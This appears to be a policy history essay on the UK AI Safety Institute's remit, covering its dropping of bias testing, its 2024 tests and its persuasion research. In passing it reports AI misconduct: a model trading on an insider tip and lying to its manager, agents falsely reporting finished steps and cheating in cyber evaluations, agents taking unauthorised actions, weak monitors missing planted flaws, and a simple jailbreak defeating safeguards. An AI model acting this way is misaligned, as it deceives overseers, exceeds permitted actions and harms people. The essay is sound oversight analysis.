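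The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes the two kinds of risk the government chose for the summit. These were misuse, such as a biological or cyber attack with the help of AI, and loss of control over advanced systems. The government also recognised bias, discrimination, misinformation and mass automation as risks, but considered them "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies. In Britain that meant the work it had announced in its white paper on AI regulation.

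Baroness Lloyd gave much the same reason in October 2025 for the institute's limited work on bias, so her argument was not an excuse invented later. In 2023, however, the government applied the same argument to a two-day meeting with a crowded agenda, and was about to give the institute a much broader remit.

That remit included bias from the day Sunak announced the institute, 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) promised that the institute would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all".

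The rest of the speech was much more about the other end of that range. Sunak warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and could help terrorists and criminals. He quoted the May statement on extinction and said there was even a risk, in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this. He justified a government laboratory by saying that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. That argument does not apply to testing for bias, which universities and charities can do if they have access to the models.

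Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports that experts thought there was still too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms that AI was already causing. But the UK government had just published a discussion paper on frontier AI that did address such harms, with a section on "Bias, Fairness and Representational Harms" alongside others on misuse and loss of control.

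### What the taskforce showed at Bletchley

On 1 November the taskforce opened the summit with ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Three months later the AI Safety Institute (2024) published a summary of the research behind them. It cautioned that the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field and were not robust evaluations.

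To study misuse, the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyber attack into tasks, such as finding a weakness and extracting data, and compared the performance of language models with that of experts. The researchers concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. They relied on expert judgement and did not test novices working without AI, so they could not measure how much difference the models made. The taskforce's own researchers tested a series of models on 101 microbiology questions. The share of correct answers rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. With another company, Faculty, they found that basic prompting immediately got past a model's safeguards.

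The work on loss of control came largely from partners in the AI safety community. METR, then called ARC Evals, told an AI agent to steal a student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. Apollo Research put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model acted on the tip 70% of the time and often lied to its manager afterwards. Redwood Research had a weaker model check code written by a stronger one, and the weaker model missed about half of the security flaws the stronger one had planted. These were simple, artificial set-ups, and the institute warned that Apollo's did not show how likely such behaviour would be in real use.

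In its work on societal harm, the taskforce first repeated a study by Bianchi and colleagues, who had found that image generators reproduced stereotypes. It used the same prompts on a newer and wider range of models. The images were better but still showed stereotypes.

It then designed its own test of whether a language model would give teenagers different careers advice because of their sex or their parents' occupations. The researchers invented profiles with various hobbies, personalities and school interests, and had the model act as the teenager's friend, as some apps do. They chose careers advice because bias in it could affect what a person later earns. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, the model suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat 13% of the time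 and historian 74%.

The test was a serious piece of work, though a single example does not establish how biased models are in general. The taskforce had designed the test specially, but borrowed much of its material on loss of control from METR, Apollo and Redwood. In the autumn of 2023 the taskforce was evidently able and willing to study bias in frontier models.

The order of events gives the staff explanation some support here, though critics of the institute would not expect staff to have favoured research on bias. The government had put bias outside the summit's focus. The taskforce then brought in Siddarth and Huang, and eight weeks later it presented research on bias at the summit. Sunak didn't promise that the institute would study bias until 26 October, when preparations for the demonstrations must have been well advanced. The most likely explanation is that people inside the taskforce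 wanted the subject included. Officials may also have hoped to answer critics such as Harding, and ministers could have asked for it privately.

### The declaration and the testing agreement

On the day of the demonstrations, 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which had no legal force. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the full text. The signatories listed fairness, privacy and "bias mitigation" among the issues that needed attention, and called all of them "critically important". They also saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

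The declaration mentions bias in a passage that welcomes the work of existing international bodies. The next passage, on frontier AI, covers catastrophic harm and leads to an agenda for action. Under that agenda, the signatories would build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop testing tools and improve the public sector's own capability, none of which would require a government to test models for bias.

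Some delegates objected to this order of priorities. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". But they wanted current harms tackled "with the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as frontier risks, and they mentioned biased training data, discrimination and inequality. Britain repeated in the summary that its institute would examine social harms, including bias.

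The next day, a smaller group reached the agreement on testing. It included ten countries, the European Union and the leading AI companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed that it was important to work together to test the next generation of models. They also agreed that tests should take place before and after deployment and concentrate on critical areas such as "national security, safety of the population" and capabilities that could cause "significant societal harms".

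The agreement does not mention bias or discrimination. It does not mention catastrophe or loss of control either, so the institute's later work on those subjects did not follow directly from it. "Significant societal harms" could cover discrimination, but also disinformation, election interference or emotional dependence on chatbots. Britain was much more specific about timing. The institute's first milestone was to have its evaluation process ready for the next generation of models, including those due in 2024.

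### The founding paper

Donelan presented the institute's founding paper to Parliament that November. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) defines AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI. These harms can be physical, psychological, social or economic, and can affect anyone from an individual to the whole world, so the definition includes an unfair rejection by a recruiter's software.

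The department expected the institute's early evaluations to cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, or abilities that could help someone to commit cybercrime, obtain weapons, misuse biology or chemistry, or spread disinformation;
- societal impacts, including psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, damage to democracy, "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination";
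- the safety and security of the systems themselves, especially whether attackers could get past the safeguards;
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself, resist human intervention or help to create more powerful AI.

The department sounded more certain about societal impacts than about loss of control. It wrote that existing harms "will likely increase" as society adopted AI, but only that there "may be a risk" of people losing control of it. In her foreword, Donelan said that some of the risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising". She then quoted the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, who thought it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

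Elsewhere, the paper also lists a technique for analysing training data for bias as a possible research project, an idea the UK government repeated in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The department used bias to illustrate the word "sociotechnical", which describes an approach that considers society and technology together. It wanted an interdisciplinary team that included more than technical experts, with the taskforce's researchers at its core. As written, the plan did not limit the institute to catastrophic risks.

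But the plan for studying bias relied partly on data that nobody had agreed to supply. The department wanted to do some evaluations of societal impacts after a model's release, using usage records and incident reports. Companies had pledged access to their models, but the testing agreement did not oblige them to hand over usage records or training data. The institute could run more tests like the one on careers advice, but it would need more data to find out whether a model was treating real job applicants unfairly.

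The department also told the institute to avoid duplication and concentrate on research that others could not or would not do. It named several organisations already working on societal impacts in Britain, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. It wanted the institute to build on their work, but a manager short of staff could have taken the list as a reason to leave research on bias to those organisations. The department gave no comparable list for loss of control, and it argued that only governments had access to the sensitive knowledge needed for national security research.

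### What ministers required and what they left open

Ministers and the summit, rather than the institute's researchers, decided that it would test the most advanced models before and after release, starting with those due in 2024, although Hogarth thought the taskforce's demonstrations had helped persuade the companies to agree. The institute also had little choice about running national security tests, because Sunak had based the case for a government laboratory on them and the testing agreement explicitly named national security.

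The requirement to study bias was weaker. Sunak had promised it and Donelan's department had put it in writing, so dropping it entirely would have contradicted both. But the department applied the word "likely" to all four areas of evaluation, and said the institute would adjust its activities within its general mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. That mission suits research on new dangers better than research on familiar ones. Neither minister set a minimum number of bias tests, a budget for them or a deadline for reporting results.

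Loss of control had no such guarantees either, but a group of researchers and partners had worked on it for years, and it was one of the summit's two main subjects. Work on bias was backed by a pledge from the prime minister, one promising experiment and three specialists, two of them on loan from another organisation.

By February 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers, too few to cover everything in the founding paper before the next models arrived. The paper did not explain how to choose among the four areas, so the choice was largely up to Hogarth and the people he had hired.

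## December 2023 to December 2024: bias leaves the test list

The institute published its first testing plan in February 2024. Its founding paper, published three months earlier, had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the likely subjects for testing, but the plan mentioned neither. Ministers had not publicly asked for the change, and the Seoul summit, where governments agreed to work on severe risks, was three months away. The institute's own leaders probably made the choice. They had about two dozen researchers, and ministers gave no sign that they would object.

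### The February plan

In December 2023 ministers were still leaving the institute's remit open. At a hearing of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, James Davies, a Conservative MP, asked Donelan whether she expected it to expand. She named the institute's three functions (evaluation, research and sharing information) and said the government would "constantly have to evaluate" what else it should or should not be doing. At the same hearing, Sarah Munby, the department's most senior official, cited fairness as an example of something regulators could already handle. She said data protection law required fairness and non-discrimination, so the open question was what guidance the Information Commissioner's Office should give.

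Hogarth announced the testing plan in his progress report of 5 February. The plan had four headings, like the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but named fewer risks under each.

| Founding paper, November 2023 | Testing plan, February 2024 | No longer named |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities: cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation, obtaining weapons | Misuse: chemical and biological capabilities, cyber attacks | Persuasion and disinformation |
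| Societal impacts: psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, bias, democracy, discrimination | Societal impacts: how using AI affects people, and what tasks they use it for | All the specific harms |
| System safety and security: weak safeguards, insecure model weights | Safeguards: how well they withstand attempts to get round them | Security of the weights |
| Loss of control: deceiving operators, self-copying, resisting intervention, building stronger AI | Autonomous systems: deceiving people, self-copying, building stronger AI | Resisting intervention |

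Bias was therefore one of several omissions, so it is less likely that somebody singled it out. But the other three headings kept their main subjects, while every harm the founding paper had listed under societal impacts was dropped. A researcher could still have studied bias under the new wording, but the plan did not require it. Hogarth continued to call the project a "sociotechnical evaluation", a term the department had illustrated three months earlier with the example of bias.

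The AI Safety Institute published a fuller account of its approach on 9 February, with the same four headings and much the same wording. The new account moved persuasion under autonomous systems, as something an AI agent might do to people. It also included a case study on bias, covering the image generators and careers advice the institute had tested for Bletchley. The institute said it wanted to build on this work with tests closer to how people really use chatbots, concentrating on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. It still thought its bias research worth publishing, but was treating it as a starting point for research on something else.

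The institute said it had chosen its subjects after consulting people in industry and academia, and that it wanted to test where it could "add most value". It would begin with risks that were "both significant and plausible" and for which it had the skills in-house or could find a partner with them. It expected to build the capacity to work on other risks "in time". It did not say which of these reasons applied to bias.

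Donelan knew about the approach by the time the fuller account appeared. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024) lists a letter from her about it, dated 8 February, three days after Hogarth announced the plan.

### Arrivals and departures

Hogarth announced four senior staff changes along with the plan. Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, where he had led the team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Before that he had led a similar team at OpenAI. He was best known for "debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge. Hogarth recalled that in July 2023 a potential recruit had doubted whether the taskforce would ever get someone like Irving, and he invited other researchers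 to work with Irving and his colleagues.

Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, took charge of societal impacts. He had worked with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. The institute promised him a team of researchers, engineers and behavioural or social scientists. His discipline suited the plan's new question about how using AI affects people, and he later led research on influence. A specialist in algorithmic discrimination would probably have organised the work differently.

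David Krueger, the alignment researcher from Cambridge, returned to "academia and advocacy around AI safety" after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, would not serve as one. Hogarth wrote that they had agreed to "find other ways of collaborating on our shared objectives", in part so that she could concentrate on her other projects, but he gave no other reason. Chowdhury does not appear to have published her own account, so it is unclear whether she disagreed with the plan, lacked the time or left for an unrelated reason.

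Hogarth reported both departures in a paragraph about using the months since the summit to focus the team on a "core research and engineering roadmap". This is weak evidence that the institute was pushing out people who studied social harms. It could suggest that Chowdhury's work did not fit the roadmap, but Krueger left too, and his subject was close to the centre of the programme. The three remaining research directors were Irving, Summerfield and Yarin Gal, the Oxford machine-learning specialist, and none of them was known for research on bias.

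By May the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, up from 23 in February, and was aiming for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Jade Leung, who had come from OpenAI, became chief technology officer. Perrigo describes her main task, apart from hiring, as designing and overseeing tests of whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. He calls the tests of whether models could escape human control "more speculative". According to AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the external advisory board included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser.

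### How the tests worked and what they found

In April 2024 the institute tested five publicly available language models, using three kinds of capability test and a test of safeguards. It published the results on 20 May and referred to the models by colours to keep them anonymous.

Specialists wrote more than 600 chemistry and biology questions, which the institute kept private. Some resembled a novice's questions and contained misconceptions that the models had to notice. Others resembled an expert's and covered narrow topics in technical language. The models had to answer in their own words, since multiple-choice questions would have let them guess. For comparison, people with doctorates or relevant work experience answered questions from the same set, with web search and up to an hour for each question.

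A separate AI model marked the answers as correct, partly correct or incorrect. It rarely accepted answers that human markers had rejected (less than 1% of the time), but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. The institute measured agreement between markers with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The score was 0.52 between the model and human markers, and 0.8 between two human markers.

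Most of the models did about as well as the experts. One was clearly worse because it gave more incomplete answers, and another was slightly worse. Only two experts answered the basic biology questions, and three answered each set of questions on advanced chemistry and laboratory automation, so other experts might have set a higher or lower standard. Good answers also do not show that a novice could carry out the work in a laboratory. The institute said it would next test longer scientific tasks and was running uplift studies.

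The institute tested models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" challenges. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a file or on a server, and the model has to find it, for example by writing a program or breaking a weak code. A computer can mark the result instantly because there is only one right answer. The institute took 83 challenges from a competition for high school students and 12 from one for university students. It also wrote 10 new ones, because solutions to the existing challenges might have been in the models' training data.

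The best models solved more than half of the high school challenges. On the university challenges, they could sometimes work out how a program functioned but made no progress on any other type of problem. They did about as well on new challenges as on published ones, so they had probably not just memorised solutions. The scoring was generous because a model passed a challenge if it succeeded in any of three attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 66% of such challenges if its attempts were independent (1 − 0.7³). The scores therefore better indicate what a persistent attacker might get out of a model than how often it succeeds on a single try.

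To test autonomous capability, the institute gave models longer tasks, mostly in software engineering. A language model on its own only produces text, so the researchers connected it to software, known as a scaffold, that let it run programs, enter commands and edit files. The model took a step, read the result and decided what to do next until it finished or reached its text limit. The institute measured difficulty by how long a human expert would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a computer, took an expert less than an hour. Long ones, such as building a web application, could take 4 to 20 hours. Most of the tasks came from public collections, including all but one of the long ones, which METR had supplied.

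Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. A third completed fewer than 10% of the short tasks, and the institute did not test it on the long ones. On short tasks, the models often failed because of small coding errors. On long tasks, they began with good plans but did not check their work enough or failed to correct early mistakes. They sometimes reported finishing steps they had not finished.

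The institute tested safeguards by asking four of the models harmful questions, first plainly and then with a simple trick, or jailbreak. One well-known trick is to tell the model to start its reply with words of agreement. Without a trick, most of the models usually refused, though one complied with up to 28% of the institute's private questions. With a trick, every model complied at least once in five attempts for almost every question. Repetition matters here too, because a model that refused half the time would still comply at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time. The researchers also tried the tricks with harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy, so an attacker could expect correct answers.

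These results were for models that anyone could already use, and testing before release was harder to arrange. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to open up their models had not yet done so. TIME later established that by January 2025 the institute had tested at least three models before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Two people with knowledge of the Gemini test told the magazine that the institute had found no significant new risks.

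The institute tested Claude jointly with its American counterpart. Their November 2024 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) covers biological tests by the Americans, with and without extra software tools, and cyber tests by the British. According to TIME, the institutes found that Claude was better than any model they had tested before at software tasks that might speed up AI research, and that testers could routinely get round its safeguards.

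The hacking scores of 2024 look very low next to the institute's more recent results. In spring 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyber attacks, according to summaries on its blog. That summer it estimated that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In July it also reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Later in 2026 it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, a risk it had listed under autonomous systems in 2024.

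Differences in test method may explain some of the change since 2024. In 2026 the institute found that giving agents more computing power changes both how capable they seem and how fast they seem to improve. The 2024 tests had strict limits, so they may have understated what the models of the time could do.

The institute's May 2024 results cover misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards, but not societal impacts, the fourth heading in the February plan. On that topic, the institute wrote only that it was researching AI's direct effects on users. Its blog lists 23 posts from 2024, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination.

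### Why the list became shorter

The founding paper had stressed the government's access to secrets, which is a good reason for a government to test for weapons risks. In practice, the testers could not use those secrets directly. TIME reports that they ran their tests on the companies' own computers and agreed not to enter classified information, while the companies agreed not to keep records of the tests. Irving explained that a tester could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, since a model that could give detailed advice on one could do so on the other. Government experts could still help choose questions that resembled the dangerous ones.

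But this reason explains only part of the programme. Nearly all the hacking challenges in the May results were public exercises for students, and METR, a non-profit, had written most of the long tasks for agents. Any organisation with access to the models could have run these tests. If the institute had kept only the tests that required a government, it would have dropped not only bias but also much of its published work on autonomous systems.

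The wish to avoid duplication has a similar weakness. Other British organisations already worked on biased AI, but METR and the AI companies also already worked on autonomous systems, and the institute still expanded its own tests of those. The department had also complained in the founding paper that outsiders could not verify the tests companies ran on their own models, which is as true of tests for bias as of tests for hacking. Universities can check chatbots for bias after release, but usually not before.

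A better argument for putting bias second is that testing before release matters more for some harms than others. If a model can help someone spread a disease, finding out a month after release may be too late. Biased careers advice does its damage gradually, and a company can correct it later, though the people it has already misled may never know. The institute came close to this argument when it wrote that chemical, biological and cyber misuse could cause "significant large-scale harm if left unchecked". The argument would justify running fewer bias tests before release, but not skipping them entirely.

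The institute's general approach also suited testing for capabilities better than testing for bias. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, described the institute's job as measuring capabilities that may pose risks. Newer models usually score higher on tests of what a model can do, but they may do better or worse on tests of whether a model treats similar people differently. The institute chose models partly by how much computing power their developers had used to train them, which is a reasonable guide to capability. Someone looking for unfair treatment would care more about how many employers or schools were using a model, even if it was two years old.

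Staff expertise probably mattered most in the case of bias. The institute said its first agenda depended on the skills it had or could borrow. METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research could supply ideas and ready-made tests for autonomous systems. The institute had designed its own bias test in 2023, but by February 2024 Chowdhury had left and Summerfield was interested in other topics. The institute had about two dozen researchers and new models were coming, so it was easier to expand work that already had a leader and partners.

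The recruits may have chosen the programme, or Hogarth may have decided to move away from bias first and then picked Summerfield to lead the kind of research he wanted. Hogarth announced the plan and the appointment on the same day, so the dates don't show which decision came first. Either way, Hogarth and a few senior colleagues at the institute seem to have made the decision, and ministers had chosen Hogarth knowing what he thought about advanced AI.

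### What ministers said about it

On the day Hogarth published the plan, SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024) reported that peers had criticised the government's "narrow view of AI safety". They mainly wanted more attention to economic opportunities, but they also asked for better assessments to deal with discrimination and bias, which gave ministers a chance to put bias back on the test list. The peers thought a catastrophe was unlikely within three years, although they could not rule one out.

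Donelan (2024) replied on 17 April that the first stage of the institute's testing would focus on misuse, loss of control and societal harms. She specified types of misuse (cyber, biological and chemical) but not types of societal harm. She mentioned bias when describing the AI Risk Register, a list kept by the Central AI Risk Function, another team in her department. That team identified risks and coordinated other departments' work on them. Its work is useful, but listing bias in a register does not show whether a new model is biased.

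Donelan traced the institute's focus to the government's discussion paper of October 2023, but that paper included a section on bias, so it cannot explain why the subject was dropped. She also agreed with the peers that the institute needed a diverse range of skills, and promised to appoint more "sociotechnical experts". She cited the institute's 168 years of frontier AI experience as evidence of its existing strength, though that measure did not count expertise in law or sociology.

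The public record contains no sign that, before the July 2024 election, ministers told the institute to stop testing for bias. Donelan's reply came ten weeks after the plan and reads as approval of a decision already taken. She or her officials could have given the instruction in private. Munby's remarks in December suggest that the department already saw fairness as a matter for regulators, and Hogarth, who worked closely with it, would have known that.

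### The Seoul summit

Britain and South Korea hosted the second AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration on cooperation there, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. Sixteen companies also promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. More organisations joined later, as the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records.

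The ministers' statement on the second day was the most relevant to the institute's tests. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. These thresholds are the points at which a model's abilities would be too dangerous without suitable protections. The statement named chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight.

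These subjects closely match the institute's programme, but the institute had chosen them by February and may itself have influenced the statement. Hogarth wrote in his February report that members of his team had already been to Seoul twice that year to help prepare the summit. Britain was a co-host, and the institute was the most experienced government body in the field, so its staff had ample opportunity to suggest which risks the statement should name. The statement also does not account for the whole programme, since the severe risks that Ilott and Leung quote from it do not include cyber attacks, which were the subject of much of the institute's testing.

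The Seoul agreement gave the institute new work on severe risks. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute was working with industry, academics and other governments to turn the agreement into specific thresholds. It also organised a conference for companies to compare their safety policies. Because the team was still small, this work made a return to testing for bias less likely.

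### The change of government

Labour won the general election on 4 July 2024, and Peter Kyle replaced Donelan as technology secretary. On 26 July Kyle told Parliament that the government would pass a law to put the institute on a statutory footing and give it a permanent remit to make AI safer (Kyle 2024, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*). He did not change its list of tests. The law would apply to the few companies developing the most powerful models, with a focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", and would create no new rules for organisations that use AI. As under the Conservatives, existing regulators would therefore oversee employers and banks, whose use of AI can lead to discrimination.

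The programme continued much as before. In November Ilott and Leung listed the same subjects as the February plan: cyber attacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous agents, safeguards and the impacts on society. The joint tests of Claude and o1 followed in the same weeks. In *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, the science minister, Vallance (2024), told peers on 21 November that the institute's "core goal is to make frontier AI safer". On bias, he pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a separate scheme that funded ways of dealing with it. He added that the Central AI Risk Function was working with the institute on broader risks. Donelan had divided the work in much the same way in April.

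This period offers one of the clearer comparisons between ministers' and staff's influence in the institute's history, because the governing party and the technology secretary changed while Hogarth, Ilott, Leung and Irving all stayed. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the ministerial adviser who had helped to create the institute, left in August, but its direction did not visibly change afterwards. If each technology secretary had set the programme's details, we would expect at least some of those details to change under Labour.

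The comparison is limited because Kyle and Vallance may have agreed with what they inherited. Labour also had a practical reason to leave the institute alone, since the institute still depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Vallance told peers that voluntary testing was the right approach, even as the government was promising binding rules for the same companies. Kyle first publicly changed the institute's identity in February 2025, when he renamed it to reflect what he called its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications".

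## 2024 to 2026: research on society becomes research on influence

The institute's work on societal impacts changed subject after Chris Summerfield arrived in early 2024. Bias had just been removed from the list of tests, and his researchers turned to how AI systems change what people think, feel and do. They ran a very large set of experiments on political persuasion, then others on personal advice and emotional attachment to chatbots. The institute has therefore studied more than catastrophes, but it mostly chose questions that experimental psychologists know how to answer, and discrimination was not among them.

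### Summerfield and his colleagues

Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour. He leads the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, according to the AI Security Institute, where he was still a research director in 2026. In 2017 he, Demis Hassabis and two other colleagues wrote a review of what AI researchers could learn from the brain. He later helped run DeepMind experiments in which a language model drafted statements for groups of people who disagreed about politics. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part, and they tended to prefer the model's statements to those of human mediators.

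For its experiments on persuasion, the institute recruited thousands of members of the public, had them discuss their views with a language model and measured how their opinions changed.

Several of his colleagues had also studied influence. Kobi Hackenburg, who co-led the persuasion experiments, came from the Oxford Internet Institute, where he and Helen Margetts had tested whether AI could make political messages more convincing by tailoring them to individuals. Anna Gausen, who presented the team's results in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, had modelled the spread of misinformation at Imperial College London.

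Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the main experiment on attachment to chatbots, is an exception. In 2021 she and her colleagues published *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, which measured how GPT-2 associated jobs with people's sex, ethnicity and religion. In early 2024 the institute could plausibly say that it lacked the skills to study bias. That explanation is weaker for the following years, when Kirk had those skills but was running one of its largest studies on attachment instead.

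By May 2025 the institute had split its old heading of societal impacts into human influence and societal resilience. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* described human influence as the study of how AI could manipulate, persuade or deceive people. Under societal resilience, a new activity that year, the institute would track how businesses, organisations and individuals were using AI and what large-scale risks resulted.

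### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The institute's best-known study of influence, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers came from the institute, Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT, and Summerfield was one of the two senior authors.

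Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for and which of eight strategies to use, such as telling stories or appealing to the participant's moral values. Conversations could last from two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants would have received the same fee for stopping after two turns. The researchers compared the participants' average final rating with that of a control group that had not had a persuasive conversation.

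When the researchers simply told a model to be as persuasive as it could, average agreement among people who talked to it was 8.3 points higher than in the control group. Many of them could have moved a little without crossing the midpoint, so this figure is not the percentage who changed sides.

GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word argument it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the conversations remained.

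The researchers wanted to know whether the largest models would give their owners a growing advantage, whether people with few resources could train a persuasive model, and which strategies worked. They measured the effect of several changes separately.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, of similar size but trained differently in its later stages | 3.5 |
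| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (open models only) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers estimated that even a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points, less than the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. Selecting replies raised the effect of a small open model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive system without a leading company's help or safeguards.

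The most successful strategy was to provide a lot of information. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. Using personal details to tailor messages to individuals added little, which is reassuring for people worried about political "microtargeting".

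But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The researchers used another AI model to check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The checking model rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

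False claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones.

The researchers estimate that combining the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that almost 30% of the model's claims would be inaccurate. These are large effects, but the participants were paid to take part in a survey, and few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. The experiments are better evidence of how persuasive AI can be to someone who keeps talking to it than of how much it has changed public opinion.

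Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI has since out-persuaded a group of experts that included four world debating champions. Political campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly now use AI to hold written conversations with the public, so the institute's choice of subject looks better justified than it did in 2024.

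### Elections, deception and personal advice

The institute began surveying the public before it ran the persuasion experiments. In 2024 it asked more than a thousand people how human a chatbot should seem. Most British respondents thought AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it was not human.

The 2024 general election provided another topic, and the institute later summarised the research in "Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?" *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes a survey of 2,499 people, which found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot in the week before the election to find political information relevant to their vote. The researchers also ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, in which talking to a chatbot increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false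 ones about as much as searching the internet did. This is a useful check on the persuasion results, because these chatbots were answering voters' questions, while those in the persuasion experiments were instructed to change people's minds.

To study deception, the team devised a game in which one player, the detective, had to work out another player's gender by chatting. The other player might be honest or lying, and an AI could play either role. In later games with 16,000 people, participants had an incentive to withhold information from partners they thought were AIs. Gausen reports that the AI systems were still better than humans at extracting secrets.

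The May 2025 agenda also covered whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers helped or harmed people. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found later in 2025 that people reported following a chatbot's advice on these subjects after a 20-minute conversation. In 2023 the taskforce had tested whether a model treated teenagers unequally when giving careers advice, but by 2025 researchers were studying whether people act on AI advice and how it affects them.

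### Attachment to chatbots

In December 2025 Kirk and her colleagues published their experiment on emotional attachment. They used a steering vector to make versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much they behaved like a friend. A steering vector is a pattern in a model's internal calculations that corresponds to a type of behaviour. Adding more of this pattern makes the model more likely to seek a relationship with the user, for instance by mirroring the user's emotions, while subtracting it makes the model more distant.

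*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which 297 people compared the model at different settings, to check that users noticed the change and that the replies still made sense. In one study, 1,506 people used a chatbot once, and 86.5% of them returned for a follow-up a month later. Another 2,028 signed up for a study of repeated use.

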